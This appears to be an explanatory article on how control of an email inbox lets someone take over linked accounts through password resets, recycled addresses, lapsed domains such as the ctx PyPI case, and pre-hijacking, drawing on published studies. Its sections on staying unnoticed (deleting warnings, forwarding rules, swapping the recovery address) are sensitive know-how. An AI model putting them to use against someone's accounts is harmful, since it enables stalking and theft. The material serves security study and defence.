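# How control of an email inbox gives control of other accounts

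## How websites came to use email to let people back in

Most online services let users reset a forgotten password by email. The service sends a message to the address on file, and whoever opens it can set a new password. People in web security have therefore claimed for more than twenty years that anyone who can read a person's email can usually get into that person's other accounts. In *Forgot Your Password Best Practices*, a post to a web security mailing list, Smith (2003) reported from a quick check that Amazon required only access to the associated mailbox for a reset. Li, Wang and Sun, in *Email as a Master Key*, later found the same at the large majority of the popular sites they examined.

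Someone who controls an email inbox can usually take control of the accounts linked to it. However, some services require more than the emailed message for a reset, and a few offer no email reset at all. Whether access to the inbox is enough depends on what a service checks at login and what it checks instead during a reset.

### What a login checks

An account is a record that a service keeps for one user, along with whatever the service needs to recognise that user again. *Pre-hijacked accounts* (Sudhodanan and Paverd, 2022) describes a typical record: a username, an email address, a password, a phone number, perhaps the user's identity at another provider such as Facebook, and identifiers for the sessions now open. In this example the username and the email address are the same, as they are at many real services. The name a user types at login, which many strangers may know, is therefore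 also the address where the service sends help.

An authentication factor is a kind of proof used to log in, such as a password, an emailed code or a phone. Two-factor authentication requires two different factors, such as a password and a code from a phone app, so a thief who has only the password can't log in. A passkey replaces the password with a pair of cryptographic keys. The private key stays on the user's device or syncs between the user's devices, and the device uses it to sign a new challenge at each login. The service holds only the matching public key, which a thief can't use to log in.

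Users often lose the credentials they use to log in. Rao, Sonkeri and colleagues (2025) reported in *Lost & Found*, a talk at the Black Hat security conference, that four in five users had forgotten at least one credential in the previous 90 days. Others still have their credentials but cannot reach them because they have lost their phone or are using a new laptop. In an office, an employee can go to the system administrator, who knows them by sight. A website with millions of users has nobody who can recognize them all, so it needs an automated procedure.

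Some websites emailed users their forgotten passwords. The essay *Don't E-mail me my password* calls this dreadful policy because a site that can email a password must be keeping a copy of it. Almost everybody reuses passwords, so a breach of that site also endangers accounts elsewhere. As a fallback, the essay suggested a random temporary password. The reset link, now familiar, avoids sending any password.

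### One reset, step by step

A password reset is the procedure by which a service lets a user set a new password without knowing the old one. It turns on a reset token, a one-time code or link that the service sends out and accepts back as proof of identity. Garfinkel (2005), in *Design Principles and Patterns for Computer Systems That Are Simultaneously Secure*, an MIT doctoral thesis, set down the basic recipe, and the sequence that Rao and colleagues drew twenty years later is much the same:

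1. At sign-up the user gives the service an email address. This becomes the recovery address, the one to which the service will send reset tokens. A careful service first mails a confirmation request there, since a slip of the keyboard can name a stranger's mailbox.
2. Some time later the user clicks "Forgot password?" and types in the address or the username.
3. The service generates a reset token at random and stores it with the account's name and an expiry time.
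4. The service mails the token to the recovery address, usually inside a link.
5. The user opens the message and clicks the link, or copies the code into the web page. Either way the token travels back to the service.
6. The service compares the token with its stored copy. If the two match, the time has not run out and nobody has used the token before, the service shows a form for a new password and cancels the token.

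The token must be hard to guess. A string of 128 random bits has 2^128 possible values, roughly 3.4 × 10^38, which is too many for any attacker to search. A six-digit code has only a million, so a service that uses short codes must limit the number of tries.

Garfinkel's procedure already called for reset tokens that expire quickly and work only once, but services do not always follow this. Rao and colleagues audited 22 popular websites, and their bad examples include tokens that last a week and tokens that still work after use. Under such policies, an old reset message in a mailbox may still give access to the account.

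Anyone who knows the address can request a reset, because a user who could already prove their identity would not need one. Bonneau's lecture *User authentication on the web* (2012) shows a reset message from the music site Last.fm. It begins "Someone requested that your Last.fm password be reset" and includes advice to ignore it if the request came from somebody else. At that point, Last.fm did not yet know who had made the request. On its own, this openness is mostly a nuisance. A prankster can fill a mailbox with reset messages, or make so many requests that a service may block the account, but can get no further without the token. Ignoring the message is good advice as long as the owner is the only one reading the mail.

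The token works for whoever presents it. Sudhodanan and Paverd describe it as a "secret capability", a computer security term for an object that gives a right to anyone who holds it. A returned token shows that somebody could read a message sent to the recovery address, and the service treats that person as the account's owner. A stranger with access to the mailbox can therefore request the reset and collect the token, following the same six steps as a customer who has forgotten the password.

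*Is It Really You Who Forgot the Password?* (2024) found that some popular services adjust the recovery procedure to how risky the request appears, as many already do at login. On these services, an unusual reset request may require more than the emailed token.

### Logging in by the same proof

If reading an email is enough to reset a password, the password begins to look like a formality. *Simple Universal Authentication System*, a GNUCITIZEN blog post, argued that the inbox was already a universal authentication system and that sites might as well use it for ordinary logins. The idea came from its author's habit of resetting forgotten passwords, which had become so routine that getting an account back took about twenty seconds and no thought.

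van der Horst and Seamons, in *Simple Authentication for the Web*, turned the same thought into a working protocol. A user types an email address and no password. The site picks two random strings of equal length, C and E, and computes a third:

U = E ⊕ C

The symbol ⊕ means that the site compares the two strings bit by bit and writes a 1 wherever they differ. The site keeps C, emails E to the user, and stores U as a cookie (a small file saved by a site) in the browser that made the request. To log in, the browser returns both U and E, and the site checks that they combine to give C. Each piece alone is random, so an eavesdropper who sees only the mail in transit learns nothing useful. When a small browser toolbar fetched the message, logging in took an average of four seconds through a Gmail account and 1.5 seconds through a less busy private one.

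The cookie stops a person who comes across a message that the owner asked for, because that person has E but not U. Garfinkel had suggested using a cookie in password resets for the same purpose. The cookie does not stop a person who makes the request themselves, because the site sends U to that person's browser and they can read E in the mailbox. Van der Horst and Seamons acknowledge this attack, but argue that sites with email resets are open to a similar one and have tolerated it.

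A magic link is an emailed link that logs the user in without a password. Some services email a login code instead, which the user types in. Both rely on the same proof as a password reset, the ability to read mail at a certain address. Where a service offers no other way to log in, every login goes through the mailbox. For an intruder, a magic link has an advantage over a reset. A reset changes the password, so the owner finds out when the old one fails at the next login. After an intruder uses a magic link, the owner can still log in as before, so there is no failed login to alert them.

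Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, proposed a standard way for users to prove to a website that they control an email address. It argued that because most logins can be reset by email, such a proof is "effectively a universal login system for most of the web". On this view, a username and password are a shortcut that saves the user from proving control of the address each time.

### Why services settled on email

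*Email-based identification and authentication* (Garfinkel, 2003), an article in the magazine *IEEE Security & Privacy*, made the early case for using email to identify people. It named a practice that websites had already adopted, in which an email address serves as the identifier and the ability to receive mail there serves as the proof. Its subtitle presents this as a possible alternative to public-key infrastructure (PKI), in which trusted authorities issue certificates that tie a person's name to a cryptographic key. Many experts had expected certificates to settle the question of identity online, but they require each user to obtain and look after a key, and few people ever did. Garfinkel also compared email with the older American habit of treating knowledge of a Social Security number as proof of identity, and judged email better.

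He claimed only that the method gives "functional security when used within a limited context". As van der Horst and Seamons report the argument, the wide use of email-based authentication is evidence that its risks are manageable, especially when many sites can't afford the alternatives. This is decent evidence that the risks are manageable for sites, which would presumably have dropped the method if it had ruined them. It is weaker evidence that they are manageable for users, because the site saves the cost of a help desk while much of the loss from a stolen account falls on its owner, who had no say in the design.

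Garfinkel's thesis presents email resets as a "self-service means" of recovering access to systems that people seldom use, through a system that they use all the time. It names Amazon, Expedia and Gmail among the early adopters. It also warns that the method makes it easy for people with access to email systems to compromise additional accounts, and suggests challenge questions as a further check. Researchers have since advised against such questions, so Li and colleagues were surprised to find sites that still relied on them alone.

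Email lets a service help users who would otherwise be locked out for good. Sending a message costs almost nothing, no employee has to answer a telephone, and the user needs no new device. Services can also assume that everyone already has an email address, although Internet2's *Why is email not an appropriate user identifier*, a page for universities that share login systems, warns that this and related assumptions may fail in research and education. A service that uses the email address as the username already has the recovery address, so the user has nothing more to set up. Li and colleagues add that the effort hardly grows with the number of accounts. A person with two hundred logins needs only one working mailbox, which also makes that mailbox a single point of failure.

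Resetting passwords by email can be a burden for small sites. *Resetting credentials without email*, written from a forum operator's perspective, points out that members notice at once if posting breaks, but broken reset emails can go unnoticed until someone needs one. Hiring an email delivery company solves this but adds another bill and another dependency. Neither matters much to a large service, which may partly explain why the practice spread as it did.

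Another reason websites use email resets, according to Li and colleagues, is that a reset passes the responsibility for checking identity to someone else. Van der Horst and Seamons describe email providers as authenticating users on behalf of websites. The operators of a forum that sends a reset link don't know whether the recipient got into the mailbox with a passkey or a six-letter password, and they rely on whatever login the mail provider accepts.

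A website can benefit from relying on a mail provider's security, since a large provider may well guard its logins better than a hobbyist's forum could. Sudhodanan and Paverd make a similar point about single sign-on, the arrangement behind buttons such as "Log in with Google", where the companies that vouch for users tend to invest in protecting those users' accounts. But a service that uses single sign-on chooses which companies to rely on, whereas with email the user makes that choice by typing an address. The mail provider doesn't have to agree to this or even know that the service relies on it.

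Email resets make an account less secure when the mailbox is easier to break into than the account itself. *Comparative Analysis and Framework Evaluating Mimicry-Resistant and Invisible Web Authentication Schemes* (2017) points out that these resets implicitly require the user's email account to be at least as well secured as every system that relies on it. Users may not know about this requirement, and a service has no good way to check that they meet it. Rao and colleagues observe that logins have moved from passwords to fingerprints and passkeys, while recovery still relies on email and text messages. An account that uses a passkey for login but can be reset by email alone is about as safe as the mailbox.

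A service that resets passwords by email also depends on each address staying with the same person. *Web password recovery* (2018) notes that email addresses are not permanent, so a reset message may reach someone else, who can use it to take over the account. A case like this prompted Smith's 2003 post. People bought expired domains, watched the mail that arrived there, and could then get into the previous owners' eBay accounts.

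A mail provider cannot use this method for its own mailboxes, because a user who has forgotten the password cannot open the mailbox to read the reset message. The provider has to send the token somewhere else, often to another address that the user supplied years before, and the safety of the first mailbox then depends on the second.

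## What counts as control of a mailbox

"Access to email" can mean anything from glimpsing one message on a locked phone to running a company's mail server. Mailbox control is the ability to do one or more of these things: read a mailbox's messages, send from it, delete messages, and change its settings. Someone who wants to reset another person's password usually only needs to read messages. The other abilities help them deal with support staff, keep the owner from noticing, and keep control of the mailbox for longer.

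### Knowing the address, seeing previews, reading

Someone who knows only the email address can request a reset but do nothing more, and email addresses are rarely secret. For *Domijn*, van Hove, van der Ham-de Vos and van Rijswijk-Deij (2026) bought domain names from ten companies popular in the Netherlands. For eight of the ten, the public register showed the buyer's email address. At five, that address was also the default login name for the account used to manage the domain.

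A message preview lets someone read a small part of a message without opening it. Hammann, Crabb and colleagues (2022), in *I'm Surprised So Much Is Connected*, interviewed 20 people (mean age 25.5) about how their accounts and devices connect. Almost half let their phone's lock screen display incoming text messages, so anyone holding the locked phone could read a reset code sent by text. The study did not count email previews, but they carry the same risk when a service puts a short code near the top of the message. A reset link is safer, since its token is usually too long for a preview and nobody can click it without unlocking the phone.

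Reading the whole message is enough, because the service checks only that the token has come back. In the bachelor's thesis *The security risks of unverified and recycled email addresses*, Coros (2022) describes creating a new address at mail.com and trying to register it with the blogging site Tumblr. An account already existed under that address, and Tumblr offered to email a magic link. Coros clicked it and got into a stranger's account without knowing or changing the password. A second factor would have stopped this, since the mailbox supplied only the link.

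Which messages a person can read also matters. Someone with the full archive can look up where the owner has accounts, while someone who receives only new mail has to guess or wait for a newsletter or an invoice to arrive.

### Sending, deleting and changing settings

Being able to send email from the owner's address matters most when a person, rather than a program, decides whether to restore an account. Someone who can do this can pose as the owner when asking support staff for help, and can answer their questions from the address on file.

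Van Hove and colleagues tested what help desks ask of a caller who doesn't control the mailbox. They phoned four help desks, gave the account holder's name, domain and email address, and claimed that the reset message never arrived. None let them in. One wanted a customer number, one told them to call back from the phone number on file, and two asked for a copy of an identity card, though one of these would accept a copy with everything but the name blacked out. Van Hove and colleagues contrast this with a 2017 study by Chung and colleagues, who could arrange a lot by phone. The result is reassuring about outsiders, but it is weaker evidence about someone already in the mailbox, who could answer an email to the known address, one of the checks the study recommends to help desks.

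Deleting messages doesn't help an intruder obtain a token, but it can hide what happened. Many services email a warning after a password change, and an intruder who sees it first can delete both the warning and the reset message. An intruder can also set up a filter to delete such messages as they arrive. Even if the owner sees a warning, it may come too late. At the Dutch companies, the holder of a domain receives an email when somebody changes its registration, but the change usually takes effect almost immediately.

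An intruder who can change a mailbox's settings can make their access last. A forwarding rule sends a copy of each new message to another address, and it normally keeps working after the owner changes the password, because it is stored in the mailbox's settings and runs without anyone being logged in. An intruder who can change the password or recovery address can also lock the owner out. Outside software often has to request these powers as separate permissions, so a program may have one without the others.

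### Borrowed, forwarded, supervised and shared mailboxes

A person who picks up an unlocked phone with the mail app open can read, send and delete email. Hammann and colleagues model this open session separately from full access to the mail account, because a provider may ask for the password again before allowing changes to security settings. The person therefore has partial control, which lasts until they return the phone or the owner ends the session. But if they use that time to reset the password of a shop account, they can keep using that account afterwards.

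A forgotten forwarding rule gives weaker control of a mailbox, but for much longer. Suppose someone forwards their personal mail to a work address, then changes jobs without removing the rule. Whoever now reads the work mailbox receives every reset token sent to the personal address. They can't send from that address or delete anything in its mailbox, so the owner can still see the warnings. But they have the control needed for a reset as long as the rule stands, and may not realise it.

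An employer's mail administrator can typically open any mailbox on the system, reset its password or redirect its mail, even after the employee has left the company. The administrator may be entitled to read business mail but not to enter a bank account that the employee registered with a work address. The bank's reset procedure works the same way whether or not the person using it is entitled to the account. Organisations can also reassign an old address to somebody new. Gruss, Schwarz and colleagues (2018), in *Use-After-FreeMail*, found that a national political party's official Twitter account was tied to a nonexistent address on a non-public mail system. A new party member might have been able to claim the address and use it to take over the account. The party fixed this quickly once the researchers reported it.

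Everyone who knows the password to a shared family mailbox has full control of it. Each member can reset the password of any account that another member registered with that address, then delete the reset email. This may be harmless for a streaming subscription, but it becomes a problem if a couple separates. One partner then keeps control until the other changes the mailbox password, signs out the remaining devices and checks the settings.

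### Recycled addresses

Some mail providers let other people register an address after its owner deletes the mailbox or stops using it. The new owner gets none of the old messages but controls whatever arrives from then on. Websites that still list the address for the previous owner's accounts will send reset tokens there. The 2009 break-in at Twitter depended on a recycled address.

Gruss and colleagues compare this to "use-after-free", a software bug in which a program keeps using memory it has given up, which may now hold something else. They took 607 million email addresses from leaked databases and tested a random 10,000 from each of the ten most common providers. Weighted by provider size, 33.5% of the addresses were free for anyone to register. The share ranged from 2.5% at Yandex, where addresses expired after two years, to 77% at Lycos, where they expired after 30 days.

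These figures count available addresses, and an available address need not lead to an account. Some had never existed, because people had typed them into sites that did not check. Two smaller studies came closer to the real risk:

- In an online survey of 100 people, 60 had a free email address they no longer used, and 11 had one that a stranger could register. The 11 may or may not have had accounts still tied to it.
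- Among 31 volunteers, recruited largely through university channels, six had an available address that popular websites still listed for an account. That is 19%, with a margin of error of 14 percentage points.

With the six volunteers' consent, the researchers registered the old addresses and used them to reset passwords. They found personal details such as names, phone numbers and postal addresses for all six. They got into the Amazon accounts of three, where they could have placed orders, and saw the bank details of two. Some participants had deleted their old address after a data leak, thinking this would make them safer, but it let a stranger take the address over.

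In 2018, all of the ten providers except Gmail and rambler.ru let people register addresses that had belonged to former users, though their policies may have changed since. When Gruss and colleagues reported the problem, Microsoft replied that former users were responsible for updating their accounts elsewhere. That can be hard, because people may not remember every site they joined ten years ago.

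One technical remedy is for the sender to put a date in a message header, so that the mail provider returns the message if the mailbox has changed owners since then. The cloud company AWS told businesses that Yahoo supported such a header, and advised them to ask for a second piece of personal information during resets. Gruss and colleagues found no mail server using the header in their analysis.

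### Lapsed domains and the ctx takeover

The part of an email address after the @ sign is a domain name, which its holder registers for a year or more at a time. Whoever holds the domain decides which server receives its mail, and so can read new messages to every address on it. Van Hove and colleagues note that taking over a domain does not give access to mail delivered earlier. Like the new owner of a recycled address, the new holder gets only the mail that arrives while they keep the registration.

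In leaked databases, Gruss and colleagues found 83,735 addresses at a single domain, datingeurope.net, which anyone could have registered. They registered it themselves to keep it from criminals, and set up a server that refused all mail. The first connection came within three minutes. Over five days, other servers tried to deliver about a million messages to 85,690 recipients. The researchers suspect that most were spam, so the total indicates how much mail a new owner of the domain could collect, but not how many accounts they could reset.

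A lapsed domain led to a real takeover in May 2022. PyPI, the Python Package Index, is a public collection of code that programmers download for use in their own software. One small package there, called ctx, had not changed since December 2014 and drew about 1,600 downloads a day. Its owner's PyPI account was registered to an address at a domain that had expired, and it had no second factor. PyPI's *Account Takeover and Malicious Replacement of ctx Project* (2022) gives the sequence, with times in UTC:

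- **10 May:** Somebody tried to reset the owner's password. The attempt presumably failed because nobody could yet receive mail at the domain.
- **14 May, 18:40:** A stranger registered the domain.
- **14 May, 18:52:** The stranger completed a password reset.
- **14 May, 19:18:** The first malicious version of ctx appeared, less than 39 minutes after the domain changed hands.
- **21 May:** The original, harmless version disappeared from the index.
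- **24 May:** Several people reported the takeover, and PyPI removed the package and froze the account.

The new versions sent the environment variables of any computer that ran them to an outside server. Environment variables are settings that a computer passes to its programs, and they often include passwords and access keys. PyPI estimated that 27,000 malicious copies were downloaded, but attributed most of the increase over normal traffic to mirrors, which copy the whole index automatically. The number of people who lost secrets was probably much smaller. PortSwigger, a security company, reported that the person responsible defended the act and claimed to have deleted the data.

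PyPI's *Incident Report* (2022) stressed that the takeover affected one user account and did not directly compromise PyPI itself, whose reset process had worked as designed.

Other package collections besides PyPI were exposed to this. *What are Weak Links in the npm Supply Chain?* (2021) estimated that more than 2,818 people who maintained packages on npm, a similar collection for JavaScript, might have email addresses on expired domains. Maven Central, which hosts Java packages, grants publishing rights to whoever proves control of the matching domain, according to *Zombies in Alternate Realities* (2026). A new domain holder may therefore not need a password reset there.

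PyPI began checking for expired domains in 2025. After a domain expires, the holder normally has up to 45 days to renew it at the usual price, then 30 days to redeem it for a higher fee. About five days later, the registry releases it and a stranger can buy it. When a domain enters the redemption stage, PyPI stops treating addresses there as verified and no longer sends password resets to them. Between early June and mid-August 2025, it withdrew verification from over 1,800 addresses, apparently including a first batch of 1,500, according to PyPI's *Preventing Domain Resurrection Attacks* (2025).

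The ctx domain would ordinarily have passed through the same stages, so this check would probably have blocked the reset. The check does not detect a domain transferred to a new holder before it expires, because PyPI assumes that both sides agreed to the transfer. PyPI also requires a second factor on every account active since the start of 2024, so a lapsed domain is now most dangerous for older, neglected accounts like the one behind ctx.

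### Accounts registered with someone else's address

An attacker can also have access to an account without controlling its mailbox, even when the mailbox's owner does control it. The attacker opens an account with another person's address before that person joins the service. Sudhodanan and Paverd call this pre-hijacking. When the owner of the address tries to sign up, they may see a message that they already have an account. They assume they have forgotten it, reset the password through their mailbox and start using the account, while the attacker keeps another way in.

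Between January and June 2021, the researchers tested 75 services from the 150 most popular websites for five versions of the attack. They found 56 flaws in total, and at least 35 services were vulnerable to one or more versions.

| Attack | What the attacker leaves in place | Why it survives | Vulnerable services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classic-federated merge | A password the attacker chose | The owner joins through single sign-on, and the service merges the two accounts | 13 of 54 |
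| Unexpired session | An open login | The owner resets the password, but the service does not end the session | 19 of 74 |
| Trojan identifier | The attacker's phone number, second address or single sign-on identity | The reset does not remove it | 12 of 49 |
| Unexpired email change | A pending switch to the attacker's address | The reset does not cancel it | 11 of 72 |
| Non-verifying identity provider | A single sign-on identity from a company that never checked the address | The owner joins with a password, and the service merges the two accounts | 1 of 3 |

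In three of the five, the owner successfully resets the password but the attacker still has access. Control of the mailbox therefore lets a person into an account but doesn't guarantee that nobody else has access. Someone who controlled a mailbox for only a few minutes could benefit in the same way, since a phone number they added to an account during that time might survive the owner's later reset.

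The attacks work only if the attacker guesses which services the victim will join and the victim ignores any confirmation message that arrives in the meantime. The researchers tested only accounts they had created themselves, so their figures show how many services were vulnerable in 2021, not how often criminals used the attacks. Zoom later fixed the flaws reported to it, and LinkedIn began ending other sessions by default after a password change. Instagram replied that users were responsible for spotting unfamiliar phone numbers or addresses in their profiles.

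Sudhodanan and Paverd trace all five attacks to services, or the identity providers they trust, that let people use an account before proving that they own the address. Requiring users to answer a confirmation email first would prevent the attacks but slow sign-up. Coros checked 34 sites the following year and found that 18 required this before granting access. Six restricted some features until the user confirmed, and ten did not request confirmation, although one of them, WhatsApp, identifies its users by phone number.

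## How many accounts a mailbox opens

If email is a "master key", as Li and colleagues called it, a mailbox should open any account registered to it. For a particular account, that claim has five premises:

1. The service accepts email as a way to recover the account.
2. A stranger can start the reset.
3. The person who controls the mailbox can read the reset token.
4. The service asks for nothing else before it lets that person in.
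5. The owner does not notice and undo the reset in time.

If any of these conditions is not met, whoever controls the mailbox does not get into the account or soon loses access to it. Estimates of the share of sites where control of the mailbox alone is enough to get into an account range from 18% to 90%, depending mainly on whether the owner has turned on two-factor authentication.

### Sites that reset a password by email

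The most detailed evidence comes from Wang, Arora and Reiter, in *The 2FA Illusion*. Between August and October 2024, they tested login and password reset on 50 major websites, ten each in shopping, social media, entertainment and travel, and five each in email and financial services. They logged in to each site, logged out, and clicked "Forgot password" in a private browser window to see what a reset required. Where a site offered two-factor authentication, they turned it on and repeated both tests. Two researchers did this independently and compared their records.

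Of the 50 sites, 49 let users log in with a single factor, and 48 of those accepted passwords. At 43 of the 48, an emailed token was enough to set a new password. Eight sites also accepted an emailed code or link as an ordinary login, including one that did not reset passwords by email alone. Altogether, access to the user's email was enough to get into the account at 44 of the 49 sites, or 90%.

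Four of the five exceptions relied on the user's phone. Three of these sent a code by text message or voice call, and one also accepted a code from an authenticator app, which generates short-lived login codes. The fifth required the answer to a security question as well as the emailed token. Fifteen of the 49 sites accepted passkeys, but none relied on them alone.

Earlier studies found similar results on other sets of sites. *The password thicket* (Bonneau and Preibusch, 2010) examined 150 sites, comprising the most popular on the web and a random sample of shops, news sites and communication services. According to Wang and colleagues, 80% of these sites would reset a password by email, and a third emailed the forgotten password back in plain text. In 2018, Li and colleagues reported on 239 of the 500 most visited websites. Email was part of account recovery at 232 of them and was enough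 for a reset at 213, or 89%.

These studies used different samples of sites, so the rise from 80% to 90% may not be a real trend. Over 14 years, though, they all found that a large majority of websites let users reset a password with email alone.

Phones have become a much more common way to reset a password. A registered phone was enough at 40 of the 239 sites that Li and colleagues examined, and at 29 of the 48 that Wang and colleagues tested. But 25 of those 29 sites also let users reset the password by email.

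### Starting the reset and reading the token

To start a reset, an intruder has to tell the site which account to recover. This is easy if the username is an email address, as it could be at 192 of the 239 sites in Li and colleagues' study. Some sites with other kinds of username would email it to users who forgot it. The intruder would be unable to get the username at only 12 of the 213 sites with email-only resets, which left 201 sites vulnerable.

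Some sites also check whether a login fits the user's usual pattern, using signals such as the browser, internet address and country. To test for this, Li and colleagues logged in to each site from the same computer every day for a week. Three weeks later, they returned with a different browser and operating system, apparently from another country. Only 14 sites blocked them or asked for more proof of identity. That left 194 of the original 239 sites (81%) where an intruder could get in with the mailbox alone.

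That figure probably understates how many accounts these checks protect. Eight of the 14 sites were among the 30 most visited, so they may hold a large share of all accounts. Li and colleagues cite Google's claim that its system, which uses more than 120 signals, prevented 99.7% of account compromises. Google was assessing its own product, but even a much less effective system would stop many strangers. It would do less against someone using the owner's laptop at home, because that login would look normal.

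Wang and colleagues left these checks out of their study because sites often hide whether they use them. Their figure of 44 out of 49 may therefore be too high for an intruder on an unfamiliar device.

Once the site has sent the token, anyone who can read the mailbox can normally read the token too, unless the account is registered to a different address. In these studies the researchers knew which mailbox belonged to each account, but real users may spread their accounts over a work address, a personal one and an old one they rarely open. The results are percentages of websites, so they don't directly measure how many accounts one person's mailbox opens.

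Bonneau and Preibusch cite a 2007 study by Florêncio and Herley in which the average web user had about 25 accounts with passwords. If all 25 were registered to one mailbox, none had a second factor, and 90% could be opened by email, someone who controlled the mailbox could open roughly 22 or 23 of them. The number for any one person could be very different, and people probably have more accounts now than in 2007.

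### What a second factor changes

With two-factor authentication turned on, resetting the password may not be enough to log in. To work out what is enough, Wang and colleagues write each site's rules as short logical formulas. They use these letters:

- **X** is access to the account.
- **P** is a valid password.
- **E** is a code or link sent by email.
- **S** is a code sent by text message or voice call.
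- **A** is a code from an authenticator app.
- **K** is a passkey.
- **Q** is the answer to a security question.

The symbol ∧ means "and", and ∨ means "or". An arrow pointing left means that whatever is on its right is enough to obtain what is on its left. For example, suppose a site asks for a password and a texted code at login:

X ⇐ P ∧ S

Suppose the same site resets a forgotten password by email:

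P ⇐ E

Since E is enough to obtain P, we can replace P with E in the login rule:

X ⇐ E ∧ S

Someone who can read the owner's email and text messages can log in without already knowing the password. The login rule requires both a password and a texted code, but only the code is essential, because an intruder can use the email to obtain the password.

The same substitution gives different results depending on how a site combines its login and its reset:

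| Needed at login | Needed for a reset | Enough to get in |
|---|---|---|
| P | E | E |
| P ∧ S | E | E ∧ S |
| P ∧ S | S | S |
| P ∧ E | E | E |

The last two rows describe accounts that have two-factor authentication but can be opened with a single factor. In the last row, the site resets the password by email and then emails a code as the second factor, so a person who controls the mailbox can both reset the password and read the code.

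Real sites often offer several options, which makes the formulas longer. Wang and colleagues simplified them with Karnaugh maps, grids that engineers use to remove redundant parts from circuit logic.

They found two-factor authentication at 33 of the 50 sites. With it turned on, email alone could reset the password at 18 of the 33, but it could open the account at only 6. At those six, the second factor could be an emailed code, as in the last row of the table. At the other 12, an intruder can choose a new password, but the login page then asks for something the mailbox can't provide, such as a code from an app.

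Of the 15 sites where email alone could not reset the password, 12 also required two factors during the reset, and the other three accepted a single factor from the phone.

Text messages were a bigger weakness than email on these accounts. Text messages alone were enough to get in at nine of the 33 sites, and an authenticator app alone was enough at two. In total, 12 sites had at least one of these single-factor routes, which is the "illusion" in the study's title. The access patterns that Wang and colleagues list add up to 25 sites where an intruder with both email and text messages could open accounts. An intruder who had the owner's phone with working email, text messages, authenticator app and passkeys could open accounts at all 33.

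So two-factor authentication protects well against someone who controls only the mailbox, but much less against someone holding an unlocked phone with the mailbox open.

Only one of the 33 sites required a second factor from the start, so which result applies to an account depends largely on whether its owner has turned one on. Li and colleagues found that just 35 of their 239 sites offered a second factor, always off by default. They cite a 2015 estimate that at most 6.4% of Google users had turned it on. That estimate is more than ten years old, but 44 out of 49 is still the relevant result for anyone who has kept the default setting.

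The sample of fifty sites is small, and Wang and colleagues present the sites as examples of what prominent sites do, without claiming to cover the whole web. The sample also leans towards the United States. The airlines and hotels are the US market leaders, and the financial sites are ones where at least one researcher already had an account.

The results may also be out of date. Li, Chen and colleagues found in *Understanding Account Recovery in the Wild and its Security Implications* that about 18% of sites changed their recovery methods over two years. If that rate still holds, nearly one in five of the procedures tested in late 2024 would have changed by now.

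### Asking support staff to remove the second factor

Wang and colleagues did not contact customer support, so their results cover only automated procedures. A user who has lost their phone often writes to support for help, and an intruder can do the same from the owner's mailbox.

Amft, Krause and colleagues (2023), in *We've Disabled MFA for You*, tested how sites respond when a user loses the second factor. In August and September 2022, they created accounts on 71 websites and turned on two-factor authentication. A week or more later, they tried to get back in without the second factor or any backup codes. If a site had no automated way to recover the account, they wrote to support and said they had lost a backpack with their phone and wallet in it.

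They regained access to 37 of the 71 accounts, or 52%. That figure counts every successful recovery, although Wang and colleagues describe it as the share that could be recovered with email alone. Access to the registered mailbox was enough to recover 26 accounts, or 37% of the 71. Some of those 26 had used an emailed code as their second factor from the beginning.

Support teams restored four accounts immediately after the first request, without asking any questions. Other teams asked for details such as the user's address, internet provider or account creation date. A person with access to the mailbox could find some of these details in old messages, such as the creation date in a welcome email.

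Two business services required the account owner's permission before removing the second factor. The researchers were the only users on these accounts, so the services sent the request to the same mailbox the researchers had used to ask for help, and the researchers approved it.

Other sites were much stricter. Ten refused to help anyone who lacked the original second factor or the agreed backup, and 13 asked for identity documents or similar proof, which the researchers declined to send. The researchers lost another six accounts because they had no way to reach the support team. Written policies were a poor guide to what sites would do, as nine restored access after explicitly warning that they would not.

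These results suggest that 6 out of 33 is too low an estimate for an intruder who is willing to write to support, though it is hard to say by how much. Amft and colleagues already knew their passwords, whereas an intruder might first have to reset one. Their accounts were also new and nearly empty, so some support teams saw no harm in restoring access, while others told the researchers to open new accounts. Staff might be more careful with an account that holds money or ten years of messages.

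The sites were 28 popular ones, 27 chosen at random and 16 picked because they were unusual. Amft and colleagues don't claim that the results apply to websites in general.

### Whether the owner notices in time

An owner who still controls the mailbox can usually undo a password reset by requesting another one. Intruders therefore benefit if the owner notices too late or not at all.

Krause, Suray and colleagues (2025) changed and reset passwords on 111 popular websites between September 2024 and February 2025 for *An Analysis of the Security, Usability, and Automation Capabilities of Password Update*. Many of the sites sent no notification after an update, so an intruder could change a password without the owner hearing about it.

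Even when a site sends a warning, the warning often goes to the mailbox the intruder controls. Wang and colleagues point out that the intruder may also be able to turn off these warnings permanently. A few of the sites in Amft and colleagues' study waited 3 to 14 days before removing the second factor and sent several reminders in the meantime. This gives the owner time to object, but only if they see the reminders before the intruder deletes them.

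Rao and colleagues studied how an intruder could keep access. They audited 22 of the 200 most popular sites, leaving out the top 13 and any that required a real identity. All 22 had at least one security issue, but some issues were fairly minor, such as an activity log that users were never prompted to check, so an intruder could not necessarily take over an account at every site. Rao and colleagues list 15 kinds of weakness without saying how many sites had each.

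Several of the weaknesses help an intruder who wants to go unnoticed:

- **The site lets the user skip choosing a new password.** The intruder uses the reset token to get in and leaves the password as it was. The owner's password still works, so nothing seems wrong.
- **The site does not end existing sessions.** The intruder changes the password, but the owner is still logged in on their own computer and can carry on as usual. They may not find out until they next have to type the password.
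- **The site accepts the old password as the new one.** An intruder who already knows the password can complete the reset without changing it. In the version that Rao and colleagues describe, the intruder also uses the owner's own computer, which the site trusts and does not ask for a second factor.

None of this requires programming or special tools. Rao and colleagues warn that it could suit someone who lives with the owner, such as an abusive partner who wants to monitor an account for a long time.

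Other intruders want to take the account and keep the owner out. If a site never asks for a second factor during recovery, the owner and the intruder can both keep resetting the password through the mailbox. Rao and colleagues call this an arms race. The intruder can win by replacing the account's recovery address, because the site then sends reset tokens to the new address and the owner can't request one. Some sites did not send an alert when these settings changed.

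Asking for the second factor only after the reset prevents this kind of takeover, but the intruder can still change the password. The owner's old password then stops working, and they have to reset it again and supply the second factor to get back in. Someone with the mailbox could presumably lock the owner out temporarily in this way at the 12 sites where Wang and colleagues could reset the password but not log in with email alone.

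Some sites do not ask for the second factor on a computer the owner has used before. An intruder with both the mailbox and that computer can reset the password, log in and replace the recovery address, which can make a temporary lockout permanent.

These studies show that an intruder could often avoid being noticed. The researchers tested their own accounts, so they did not measure how often real owners notice in time. Someone who uses an account every day will probably find out sooner than someone who last opened it three years ago. Owners may also be most likely to ignore warnings from old accounts.

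### Banks, purchases and encrypted data

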